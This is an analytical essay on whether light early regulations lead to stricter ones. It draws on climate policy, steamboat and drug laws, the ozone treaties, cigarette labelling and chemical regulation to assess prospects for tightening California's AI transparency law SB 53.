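The standard account of policy sequencing comes from Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, who drew their examples from Germany and California. Their working paper, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), sets out four barriers to strict policy and ways for an early policy to lower each one:

| Barrier | What an early policy can do | Example |
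|---|---|---|
| Clean technology costs too much | Subsidise it until it becomes cheap | Support for German solar power cost about €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000 and about €70 by 2017 |
| The losers are organised and the winners are not | Build up new industries, and exempt or compensate the losers | Germany's renewables companies became a political force, while over 2,100 firms won exemptions from the cost |
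| Government lacks expertise or legal powers | Give the work to an agency that can learn on the job | California's Air Resources Board had regulated air pollution for decades before it took on climate |
| Other places do nothing and attract the polluters | Spread the policy through treaties, shared standards or linked markets | Other states could copy California's car standards, and federal standards later rose |

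(The working paper prints the later solar figure as €7, apparently a slip for 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.)

The tightest barrier at any moment limits how strict climate policy can be. Cheap solar panels, for example, allow stricter policy only up to the point where hostile coal companies can block it. Showing that sequencing happened therefore requires showing that a barrier existed, that the early policy weakened it, and that the stricter policy passed as a result. Pahle and colleagues admit that these causal links are very hard to establish, and they offer their two cases as a source of hypotheses.

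Germany and California both adopted stricter policies. In the early 2000s, each aimed to get 20% of its electricity from renewables. Germany later raised its target to 80% by 2050, and California raised its target to 50% by 2030. Falling costs very likely helped, although by then global markets were driving much of the fall.

The new industries more clearly helped to defend existing climate policies. When opponents of California's climate rules put what was effectively a repeal on the ballot in 2010, renewable energy companies and electricity utilities campaigned against it, and it failed. But in Germany, there is anecdotal evidence that the renewables industry opposed a stricter carbon price because it would have replaced the subsidies the industry depended on. The early policy had created a lobby that defended it but opposed a stricter one.

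### The order in which countries adopted policies

Two cases can't show whether the pattern is general. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff looked for it in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters (*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, 2022). They sorted national climate policies into eight types, such as regulation, subsidies, research funding and carbon pricing, and recorded when each country first used each type in each sector.

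Eight policy types can come in 40,320 orders, so the researchers compared two types at a time. In the United States, for example, regulation came before voluntary agreements in three of six sectors, and the two arrived in the same year in the other three, so regulation counts as the earlier type. Doing this for all 28 pairs gives a full order for each country.

*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), a working paper, found that carbon pricing came last among the climate policies it studied in 12 of the 15 countries that had adopted it. If the order were random, it would come last in about two. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because five of the 15 got their carbon price from the same EU law. The data also leave out some of the pioneers of carbon pricing, including Sweden, Norway and Finland, because the records of their other policies were too incomplete.

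Linsenmeier and colleagues then scored each country from 0 to 48 by how many combinations of policy type and sector it had used. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year scored about 11 points higher than randomly chosen countries that had none. Adopters with higher scores also tended to start with a higher price, although that finding was less robust. In a related test, the link between the score and adopting a price weakened when the researchers accounted for differences such as national income, education and fossil fuel reserves.

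The order alone is weak evidence for a precedent effect. Carbon pricing is unpopular, so governments would probably leave it until last even if their earlier policies did nothing to make it easier. Linsenmeier and colleagues add that the influence could run the other way, because a government that already plans a carbon price may subsidise clean technology first to prepare for it. The sequences also come only from countries that adopted a carbon price. Countries without one had an average score of 23.9 by the end of 2020, not far below the 29.5 that adopters had when they introduced theirs, so a lot of mild policy had not yet led to a carbon price.

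### A carbon price that started weak

The EU's Emissions Trading System, which began as a small cost on industry, is the closest match to the argument about AI. Companies must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit, and a cap limits the number of allowances. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle traced its history in *Starting low, reaching high?* (2020), using documents and interviews with 19 experts.

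The 2003 law gave away almost all the allowances and let each government set its own cap. Governments were generous to their own industries, and the allowance price was low. A 2009 reform replaced the national caps with a single EU cap that shrank by 1.74% a year, and made power companies buy their allowances. In 2018 the EU raised the annual cut to 2.2% from 2021 and arranged to cancel surplus allowances. The price then rose to between €20 and €30.

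Leipprand and colleagues found that the weak start had helped lead to stricter policy. Low prices discredited warnings of economic ruin and also showed that the system was doing too little. Free allowances gave companies something to lobby for other than abolition. Officials, companies and campaigners learned how the market worked, and many came to want it improved. Governments were glad to give up their national caps because negotiating them with industry had been so unpleasant.

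EU renewables policy started with benefits and had more setbacks. Spain, Italy, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria paid too much for too long as technology got cheaper, then cut support abruptly. This made governments less willing to accept stricter EU rules. In 2018 the EU set a higher overall target for renewables but dropped the binding national ones. Renewables policy did make carbon pricing cheaper, but for years the supporters of the two policies competed more than they cooperated.

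Eleven of the 19 experts were German, and several had worked on these policies in government, so they had some reason to credit the design. Two also pointed out that the cap followed from the EU's international commitments, which would have lowered it anyway.

The tightening may not last, either. The carbon market has helped to cut the EU's industrial emissions by about half since 2005 (Winters, *The EU might weaken its landmark climate law*, 2026). But free allowances won industry's consent at the start, and industry still wants them. A proposal in July 2026 would let companies keep them for longer (CNA, *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*, 2026), and steelmakers and power stations could emit well into the 2040s (Makuch, *EU loosens carbon market rules to let industry pollute for longer*, 2026). By November the reform had become softer still (Euronews, *EU climate ambitions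 under threat as carbon market reform is softened*, 2026). It survived a key vote in December but still faced a revolt on the centre-right (Euronews, *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion*, 2026).

The EU is also extending carbon pricing to buildings and road transport from 2028. But ministers have doubled how many extra allowances the system can release if the price rises above €45, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026).

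### Repeal in Australia

Australia moved from mild climate policies to a carbon price, then repealed the carbon price. It had supported renewable electricity since 2001, and the National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act of 2007 required large companies to report their emissions. In July 2012 a Labor government began charging large emitters A$23 a tonne. It compensated households with tax cuts and gave free permits to trade-exposed industries. The conservative opposition promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and repealed the charge in July 2014.

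Australia repealed its carbon price despite compensation and a decade of support for renewables. Linsenmeier and colleagues list Australia among the countries without a carbon price, so their policy sequences don't show the repeal.

The reporting law survived, though. In 2016 the conservatives introduced their own limits on large emitters, which relied on the data that companies already had to report. The limits were loose, and in 2023 a new Labor government tightened them so that they would generally fall by 4.9% a year. The reporting law is a better parallel for SB 53 than any subsidy. It cost companies little, outlasted the costly rule that came after it, and made the next rule easier to run. But Australia might have adopted such limits even without the reporting law, since a government could have started collecting the data when it needed them.

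### Did mild policies cause strict ones, or did public concern cause both?

None of the climate studies described here can rule out growing public concern as the cause of both.

*Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, covering 3,917 policies in 43 countries from 2000 to 2022. Each additional policy was associated with a fall of about 0.055% in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output. Countries with more policies also tended to have stricter ones, with a correlation of 71%. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues interpret this correlation as a sign of sequencing, but they also name public demand as a reason policies become stricter, and demand alone could produce the same correlation.

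Their statistical model compares each country with itself over time and removes trends shared by all countries. This accounts for constant differences between countries, since Danes may always have cared more about the climate than Americans, and for a worldwide rise in concern, but not for concern rising faster in one country than elsewhere. They acknowledge that the model can't establish causality. It was also built to explain emissions, so even a perfect version would show whether climate policies reduce emissions, not whether early policies lead to stricter ones.

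In *Which drives what?*, a conference abstract, Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas propose to test whether past changes in targets, carbon prices or emissions help to predict later changes in the others. This would help to establish the order of events, but one change can predict another without causing it. For example, voters' concern about the climate could lead a government to set a target and, five years later, a carbon price.

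A better test would use places that got an early policy for reasons unrelated to local concern about the climate. The central and eastern European countries that joined the EU from 2004 nearly fit this description, because they had to accept its climate laws to join. According to Leipprand and colleagues, most of the later resistance to a stricter carbon market came from that region. This is weak evidence against a large precedent effect. But many of these countries depended heavily on coal, so they might have resisted even more without the early policy.

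### Starting with benefits or with costs

Supporters of sequencing often recommend starting with subsidies. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner argue in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* that California and the EU made carbon pricing easier by first building up industries with an interest in it. An AI rule like SB 53 instead starts by imposing costs, with no comparable benefit, on the same companies that a stronger rule would burden.

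That difference matters less than it first seems. Of the 15 countries with a carbon price, nine started with regulation, such as efficiency and emission standards, and only three started with subsidies. The EU's carbon market also imposed a cost from the start, and it became stricter more steadily than the EU's renewables policy did.

Subsidies also become more expensive as more people claim them, and they can benefit some groups much more than others, as Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) points out. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Huilin Luo and colleagues simulated the US energy system and found that starting with subsidies still required penalties of similar size later to reach the same long-term emissions cuts. The simulation assumes that legislators will pass those penalties, which is uncertain.

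Mild climate policies haven't led to stricter ones in the United States, and the country is withdrawing its subsidies. David Victor, one of Luo's co-authors, said the country was "removing the reward policies" meant to speed up the transition to clean energy (Clark, in *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*).

A bigger difference between SB 53 and the EU carbon market is that the carbon market had a cap from the start. The cap was far too loose, but legislators could tighten it by changing a number. Lowering SB 53's compute threshold would only make more companies publish and report. The AI equivalent of the EU's first step would be a cap on training compute set so high that nobody reached it, perhaps with free allowances for existing developers. Companies would probably fight it harder than they fought SB 53, because they could see how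 legislators might tighten it.

### Who gains from AI transparency duties?

Auditors and evaluators are the most likely equivalent of the solar industry, but SB 53 gives them little work because it doesn't require outside audits. Suppose that 15 companies, the most the Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to cover, each spent $1.1 million a year, the highest cost estimate for the first draft of New York's RAISE Act. The total would be less than $17 million, and most of it would go to the companies' own staff and lawyers. Germany's renewables surcharge was €52.70 per megawatt-hour in 2013. If customers paid it in full on 375 million megawatt-hours, roughly three-quarters of the country's consumption, it raised about €20 billion, more than a thousand times the AI companies' total.

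AB 1 would create far more work for evaluators, but an interest group created by this second rule could only help pass a third. Evaluators would gain from mandatory testing or a licensing system, but a moratorium would leave them with fewer new models to evaluate, so they might oppose one, much as German renewables companies opposed a carbon price that threatened their subsidies.

Companies that already comply are a more mixed case. Some European power companies came to favour a high carbon price after they had invested in renewables, because it raised their competitors' costs. OpenAI may have had a similar motive for seeking a tougher SB 53, though that motive came from its own security incident. Merely publishing a safety framework, unlike investing in renewables, doesn't position a company to profit from stricter rules. A carbon price also lets a power company expand its wind farms, whereas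 a cap on training compute would limit a frontier developer's main business. Developers that already comply might therefore support stricter testing but oppose a cap.

Officials may be the group whose role in climate policy applies best to AI, since they need no subsidy. Germany set up an emissions trading authority with about 160 staff, and Leipprand and colleagues credit carbon market experts inside and outside government with many of the market's later improvements. California's Office of Emergency Services is gaining similar expertise in AI, but if its officials read several years of incident reports and find nothing serious, they might conclude that the state doesn't need a stricter rule.

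## Where did light early rules come before strict ones?

Legislators have rarely passed a climate law within weeks of a disaster, so climate policy is a poor test of the rival theory that accidents produce strict rules. Exploding steamboats and poisonous medicines are a better test. In both cases, and in the case of ozone-destroying chemicals, a light or partial rule came before a strict one. For each, it helps to ask what the first rule required and cost, what happened before the stronger rule, how much the stronger rule took from the first, and whether the stronger rule would probably have come without the first.

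### Steamboat boilers, 1838 to 1852

Boiler explosions killed a reported 273 people on American steamboats between 1825 and 1830. In 1832 a House committee drafted a strict bill that required licences for all steamboats and a pressure test of every boiler at least every three months. The legal scholar Mashaw (2008) recounts that the committee doubted Congress knew enough to regulate steamboats, and the bill failed. The Senate passed another bill in early 1838. In April the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people, and by July Congress had enacted a law much weaker than the 1832 proposal.

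That law, the U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, required hull inspections once a year and boiler inspections every six months. Owners paid the inspector $5 each time, or about $15 a year. Federal judges appointed inspectors when owners asked for them. The act set no method for testing boilers and no minimum strength, and relied mostly on punishment. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get ten years for manslaughter, and if a boiler burst, courts had to presume negligence until the owner showed otherwise.

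The inspections soon became a formality. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, reported that inspectors were competing for the $5 fees and that captains could pick the most lenient inspector along their route. In ten years prosecutors had brought only 18 cases under the act. Nine ended in convictions, and six of the defendants convicted had their penalties cancelled or reduced. Congress had also required iron rods or chains for steering, but these made boats so hard to handle that it dropped the rule in 1843.

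The number of deaths depended on traffic as well as on safety. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated yearly explosion deaths and traffic on the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened. Their yearly figures add up as follows:

| Five-year period | Deaths from explosions | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37, before the first act | 437 | 0.22 |
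| 1839–43, after the first act | 316 | 0.08 |
| 1848–52, before the second act | 899 | 0.11 |
| 1853–57, after the second act | 232 | 0.02 |

Steamboat travel had been getting safer for years before the 1838 act as mechanics improved the engines. After accounting for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the act, even though travel became much safer after it passed. But they found a clear effect of the 1852 act, although deaths later rose again, with 346 between 1858 and 1860.

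The amending act of August 1852 required a yearly water-pressure test of each boiler, at well above the pressure it would carry in use. Engineers and pilots needed licences, which inspectors could revoke. Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the president, oversaw the local inspectors and made rules for them. Owners paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, modestly more than before. The required equipment probably cost them far more, since it included pumps, metal lifeboats and a life preserver or float for every passenger.

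The 1852 act kept the 1838 act's licences and $500 fine but replaced its inspection system. Several changes corrected specific failures. Inspectors got salaries instead of keeping the fees, one inspector checked hulls while another checked boilers, and an owner who had failed an inspection could not simply try another district. The technical standards came from outside the 1838 act. A Senate committee had recommended many of them in 1840, and they drew on experiments the government had paid for in the early 1830s, before any federal steamboat law existed.

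Congress passed a steamboat law of 44 sections 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson River, which killed at least 70 people. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that draws lessons from the steamboat acts for AI, treats the disaster as the reason Congress acted so quickly. The disaster may well explain the date, but Congress could hardly have worked out the whole law in 33 days, and most of its content was much older.

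The reference entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths in seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the act. That is hard to reconcile with the western rivers' total of 238 deaths for all of 1852, unless most of the 700 happened elsewhere.

A strict law would probably have come in the 1850s even without the 1838 act, because traffic had more than tripled since 1838, the death toll had risen, and the technical proposals were ready. The first act's failure also didn't lead everyone to favour stricter regulation. Burke wanted licences for engineers, but otherwise concluded that Congress should rely on tougher lawsuits and on insurers instead of more complex regulation. The 1838 act helped mainly by showing legislators which kind of inspection didn't work.

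The first steamboat act may have had more influence outside the industry. In 1874 a Senate committee cited both steamboat acts as evidence that Congress could regulate all kinds of interstate transport. Its report began the process that led to federal railway regulation in 1887. The committee used the acts as something close to a legal precedent, although the Supreme Court had already accepted in 1824 that Congress could regulate navigation.

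### Medicines, 1906 to 1938

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded foods and drugs from interstate trade. Medicine makers had to declare alcohol, opium and a few other dangerous ingredients on the label. They did not have to test a product or get permission to sell it, so compliance cost an honest company little.

The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act ran to six pages and had large gaps, according to FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981). In 1912 Congress banned false claims that a medicine could cure disease, but the government had to prove that the seller meant to defraud people, so sellers could escape by showing that they believed in their remedy. In 1913 food manufacturers sought a stricter federal rule requiring packages to state the quantity inside, because they were worried about a growing variety of state laws.

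The agency that enforced the 1906 law, which became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), did much to get it replaced. In 1933 its chief, Walter Campbell, raised the law's failings with an adviser to the new president, Franklin Roosevelt, who approved a revision the same day. Industry and advertisers defeated the first bill. FDA officials then helped to write a more moderate one and assembled an exhibition of harmful products that the 1906 law allowed. FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's official history, lists among the exhibits an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium.

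The bill was still stuck in Congress in the autumn of 1937, when a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) puts the number of deaths at 105.

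Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the agency would have had no case if the label had said "solution". Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. With help from state and local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that the company had made and distributed. The staff created by the 1906 law could therefore prevent many more deaths, though the law had failed to prevent the first ones.

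The 1938 act required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, a requirement that came from the disaster. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* describes how an official report on the deaths led to a redraft of the stalled bill, and how the redraft added a new legal category, the "new drug". The rest of the act owed more to the old law. It kept the offences of adulteration and misbranding and gave the existing agency new powers, including factory inspections.

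Congress would probably have replaced the 1906 law within a few years anyway, since negotiators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937. But without the elixir, the new law might well have concentrated on labels, fraud and cosmetics instead of requiring companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it.

Much of this history comes from the FDA, which has an interest in presenting each expansion of its powers as a response to public need. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, gives a more sceptical account in which officials look for opportunities to expand their influence, but it supports the same mechanism. Whether officials wanted to protect the public or gain power, they could press for the stronger rule because the first one had given them jobs, expertise and a reason to notice its gaps.

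### From proof of safety to proof of efficacy

Later laws built on the 1938 act in turn. In 1949 the head of the FDA took the problem of untested chemicals in food to a friendly congressman, who called for an investigation. Two years of hearings led to laws on pesticides in 1954, food additives in 1958 and colour additives in 1960. The 1938 rule for drugs rested on the idea that someone must establish a product's safety before it reaches the public. Together, the later laws applied that idea to substances added to food.

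These laws are the best evidence in the medicine case that a first rule can produce stronger ones. Congress passed them without a shock comparable to the elixir deaths, and the agency could cite the system already working for drugs. It also had the practical argument that manufacturers could test so many chemicals, which it could never have done itself.

From 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the drug industry, mainly about high prices. His bill would also have made companies prove that their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962 opponents had weakened it. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had used the 1938 act to keep the drug off the American market. Congress passed a strengthened bill that October.

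The new law had little to do with the harm thalidomide had caused. It required proof that a drug was effective, which would not have kept thalidomide out because the drug worked as a sedative. The existing safety rule had already kept it out. The scandal let Congress pass the efficacy requirement, which Kefauver had wanted for other reasons, but his proposals on prices did not make it into the law.

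The 1962 law also shows how much a first rule can shape the wording of a second. Congress kept the application that companies had filed since 1938 but required it to show effectiveness as well as safety. It also stopped applications from taking effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. A legislature starting from nothing could have chosen another approach, such as publishing independent comparisons of drugs and letting doctors decide, but adding a second test to the existing approval system was much easier.

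The requirement to prove efficacy might have come many years later without thalidomide, and might not have come in this form at all without the 1938 act. Without that act, Kelsey also could not have blocked thalidomide, and the United States would probably have had its own thalidomide disaster, which could have produced an even stricter law. A successful first rule can therefore weaken the case for a stronger one by preventing the disaster that would have led to it.

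### Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1985 to 1992

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the first global agreement on the problem, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to do research and share information but did not have to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

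The Montreal Protocol of September 1987, negotiated under the Vienna Convention, required partial cuts. Industrialised countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. They also had to freeze their consumption of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries could delay these limits by ten years.

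Unlike SB 53's duties, whose cost is modest, these cuts were expensive. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected them to cost the country more than $20 billion by 2075, although it valued the benefits in the trillions. The Vienna Convention is closer to an AI transparency law, while the Montreal Protocol is closer to the stronger rules that supporters of such laws hope for.

Two weeks after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, scientists announced results from flights through the Antarctic ozone hole that pointed firmly to chlorine from CFCs as the cause. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the heavily populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992,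 they moved the date for industrialised countries to the start of 1996.

The stronger rules relied to an unusual degree on institutions that the 1987 Montreal Protocol had already set up. The protocol required expert reviews at least every four years from 1990. It also let a two-thirds majority of members tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, if those countries accounted for at least half of members' consumption. The new limits would then bind every member without further ratification. Governments still had to ratify amendments that added new chemicals, but they could turn the 50% cut in the originally listed CFCs into a phase-out by changing numbers and dates.

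The Montreal Protocol also made a phase-out cheaper. Because it scheduled a 50% cut in CFCs, chemical companies could expect to find buyers for substitutes. It banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave governments a reason to join. In 1990 members created a fund to help developing countries with their costs, which helped bring in China and India.

The discoveries of 1987 and 1988 would probably have led to some kind of phase-out even if the Montreal talks had failed. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and DuPont's decision came straight after the scientific report. But governments would then have had to negotiate and ratify a new treaty. The protocol very likely saved several years and brought in countries that might otherwise have stayed out.

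### Did the first rules or the disasters do the work?

In these histories, the light early rules may have made the strict ones easier to adopt, or disasters and discoveries may have led to the strict rules regardless. The second explanation is popular. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article on the 1938 drug law, calls it "a commonplace assertion among scholars" that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals.

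Disasters explain much of the timing, but they have often failed to produce strict rules. An explosion that killed some 60 people on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830 led to research, and the *Moselle* explosion led to a weak law. In April 1865 an explosion on the overloaded *Sultana* killed more than 1,700 people, the worst maritime disaster in American history, yet Congress did not overhaul steamboat inspection until 1871. The disasters that quickly produced strict laws mostly came when legislators already had a proposal to pass.

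| Stronger rule | What was ready before the disaster or discovery | What the disaster or discovery added | What the first rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat act, 1852 | Technical standards recommended in 1840 | A sense of urgency | Licences, a fine and a record of failed inspections |
| Drug law, 1938 | A bill stalled in Congress | Urgency, and proof of safety before sale | The agency that sought and helped to write the bill |
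| Drug law, 1962 | A weakened bill requiring proof of efficacy | Urgency | The application to which Congress added the new test |
| Ozone phase-outs, 1990 and 1992 | A 50% cut and a schedule of reviews | Evidence that the cut was too small | A quick way to tighten the limits |

In the drug and ozone cases, the first rule strongly influenced how the later law worked, though outside events largely determined when that law came. The steamboat case is weaker because the most important parts of the 1852 act came from proposals and research that did not stem from the 1838 act.

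If a serious AI incident forced California to act within weeks, legislators could quickly amend SB 53, but they would find it harder to write a licensing system unless someone had already drafted one. Supporters of stronger regulation therefore have a reason to draft a strict bill as well as pass a light one, since a bill drafted years earlier can still shape the law that follows a disaster.

As in climate policy, changing public attitudes could have caused both the first rules and the stronger ones. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, place the 1906 act in a period when the federal government also expanded its authority over banking, insurance, transport and competition. The 1938 act was part of Roosevelt's New Deal, another wave of regulation across many industries. The move from light drug rules to strict ones might therefore reflect changing views of government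 more than any effect of the first law.

But a general change in attitudes cannot easily explain why Congress added an efficacy requirement to an existing drug application, or why governments could tighten the ozone limits so quickly. Those features came from the earlier rules, so there is much better evidence that early rules shape the content of later strict laws than that they make such laws more likely.

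### Why remembered cases mislead

These examples are well known because they ended in strict regulation. Anyone who looks back from a famous strict regime will usually find lighter rules before it, because governments tend to regulate large industries lightly before they regulate them heavily. Finding lighter rules is therefore almost no evidence that they contributed to the strict ones.

Suppose 100 industries each pose some danger, and 80 of them get a light rule. Later, 16 of those 80 get a strict rule, and so do 4 of the other 20. The chance of a strict rule is 20% in both groups, so the light rule makes no difference. But a historian who studies only the 20 industries with strict rules will find that 16 of them, or 80%, had a light rule first.

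Most strict regimes can have begun with a light rule even if light rules make strict ones less likely. If 12 of the 80 industries with a light rule later get a strict one, compared with 5 of the 20 without, the chances are 15% and 25%, so the light rule's effect as a precedent is −10 percentage points. But 12 of the 17 strict regimes, or 71%, began with a light rule.

Hindsight also affects which rule counts as the first. For steamboats it could be the 1838 act, but Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky had already passed their own safety laws, and that act built on a federal licensing law from 1793. For ozone it could be the American ban on spray cans, the Vienna Convention or the Montreal Protocol. It is easy to choose a starting point that makes the later history look like steady progress. Langlois and colleagues similarly criticize the standard account of steamboat regulation as "a kind of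 Whig history", one in which the past leads naturally to the enlightened present.

Some strict rules had no light federal rule before them. In 1901 contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis. The next year Congress required makers of antitoxins and vaccines to hold a federal licence, four years before it required truthful labels on ordinary medicines. This shows that a legislature can sometimes go straight to licensing, though the case is easy to leave out of a history of drug regulation that moves from labelling to approval.

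Studying what a strict law borrowed from an earlier, lighter one can reveal what the first rule contributed, but only in cases where a strict law followed. To estimate how often light rules lead to strict ones, researchers would have to start with a list of light rules, including those that stalled or that legislators later relaxed. They would also need comparable industries that had no light rule.

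## Where did light rules stall, block stronger ones or get relaxed?

A light rule can block a stronger one, as the US cigarette labelling act of 1965 did. It can also stall. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave regulators the power to ban chemicals, but they could hardly use it, and Congress took 40 years to fix the law. Or the government may relax the rule, as it did with its 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering once the research looked safer than scientists had feared. Like the famous successes, these cases were selected, so they show how the argument for light rules can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

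### A mild cigarette warning in place of a strict one

In January 1964 the US surgeon general reported that smoking was a health hazard serious enough to call for government action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, soon issued a strict rule. From 1965, it would have required every cigarette pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

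The tobacco companies responded by asking Congress for a law. Their lobbyist, the former senator Earle Clements, thought a warning label was unavoidable and expected elected legislators to require a weaker one than the FTC would, according to EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels*. *Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* (2020), which draws on secret company records from 1964, found that within days of the surgeon general's report the companies' lawyers were planning to use warnings as a defence in lawsuits. They also discussed a bill to stop other agencies from requiring warnings. The article argues that juries should hear this history, so it isn't neutral, but the records are the industry's own.

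Health groups also wanted a law, but a stronger one. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress' *Cigarette labeling*, the House voted to bar the FTC permanently from requiring health warnings, the Senate preferred a three-year ban, and the two chambers settled on four years. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, called the Senate's version "at least tolerable".

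The final act required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It barred federal agencies and states from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any health statement in advertisements. In a 1992 ruling reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court observed that Congress had "effectively adopted half" of the FTC's rule.

The ban on advertising rules expired in July 1969. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025) reproduces an industry document that called the prospects for that year "far less optimistic". The FTC reopened its case for warnings in advertisements, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials on radio and television, and California's Senate voted to ban print advertising. Congress then banned the broadcast commercials and required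 the label to say that smoking "is dangerous". But it also barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, this time with no expiry date.

The light rule almost certainly delayed a stricter one, because the FTC had already issued a rule that would have put the word "cancer" on every pack in 1965. The word first appeared on packs in 1985, under a law that Congress passed after the FTC had found the old warning abstract and outdated, as *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels* recounts. The delay was at most 20 years, since the companies would probably have fought the FTC's rule in court and might have won.

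The bar on state advertising rules lasted even longer, until 2009. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), who are critics of the industry, conclude in *Compromise or Capitulation* that the 1965 act "protected the industry for half a century". Other historians are kinder to the act. Allan Brandt of Harvard told Friedman (2025), in *When Cigarette Warning Labels Led to a Crackdown on Smoking*, that its rules "were very weak" but showed that government could regulate a powerful industry. The act also made the FTC report to Congress every year, and the commission used its 1967 report to recommend a warning close to its original one.

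The precedent effect was therefore negative for explicit warnings and state limits on advertising, but possibly positive for the broadcast ban. However, the ban also ended the free anti-smoking messages that stations had been obliged to air if they ran cigarette commercials. Glantz and colleagues write that these messages had influenced consumers more than the commercials did.

### The label as a defence in court

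Under the legal doctrine of *assumption of risk*, someone who knows about a danger and chooses to face it may lose some or all of their claim to compensation. *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* (Daynard and Gottlieb) describes how cigarette companies used this doctrine. The companies first denied that smoking had caused the smoker's disease. If the medical evidence was too strong, they argued that the smoker must have known the risk, since every pack carried a warning.

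Tobacco companies won almost every case from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. They were winning before packs carried any warning, so the warning label can't fully explain their success. The defence weakened after 1994, when lawyers obtained internal documents showing that companies had known nicotine was addictive. Daynard and Gottlieb, who worked on the plaintiffs' side, compare two cases from 1996. The smoker won only the one in which the jury saw evidence of concealment.

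In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court decided whether the labelling laws barred such lawsuits. It held that the 1965 act did not, because it only stopped legislatures and agencies from requiring particular statements. The broader 1969 act barred any state "requirement or prohibition" on advertising based on smoking and health, and the Court ruled that this covered a duty enforced through a lawsuit. Smokers could no longer claim that advertisements after 1969 should have contained stronger warnings, though they could still sue over fraud, conspiracy or broken promises.

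The Court conceded that Congress seemed to have been thinking mainly of state and local laws when it wrote those words. So a few words in a light rule can block a remedy that few legislators were considering. An AI developer might likewise tell a jury that it had published and followed the safety framework the law required, even if the framework was weak.

### A power to ban chemicals that regulators could hardly use

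Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976, after five years of argument and a series of scares about industrial chemicals. Environmental groups wanted companies to show that a chemical was safe before selling it. Chemical companies fought the stronger versions and accepted a compromise that required them to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical but did not require them to test it first. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without a review.

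On paper the act was not light at all, since it let the EPA ban a chemical outright. In practice the agency had to clear several hurdles:

1. It had to show that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", which meant weighing the harm against the economic value of using it.
2. It had to choose the "least burdensome" requirement that would give adequate protection.
3. It had to support all of this with "substantial evidence", a more demanding test than courts usually apply to agency rules.

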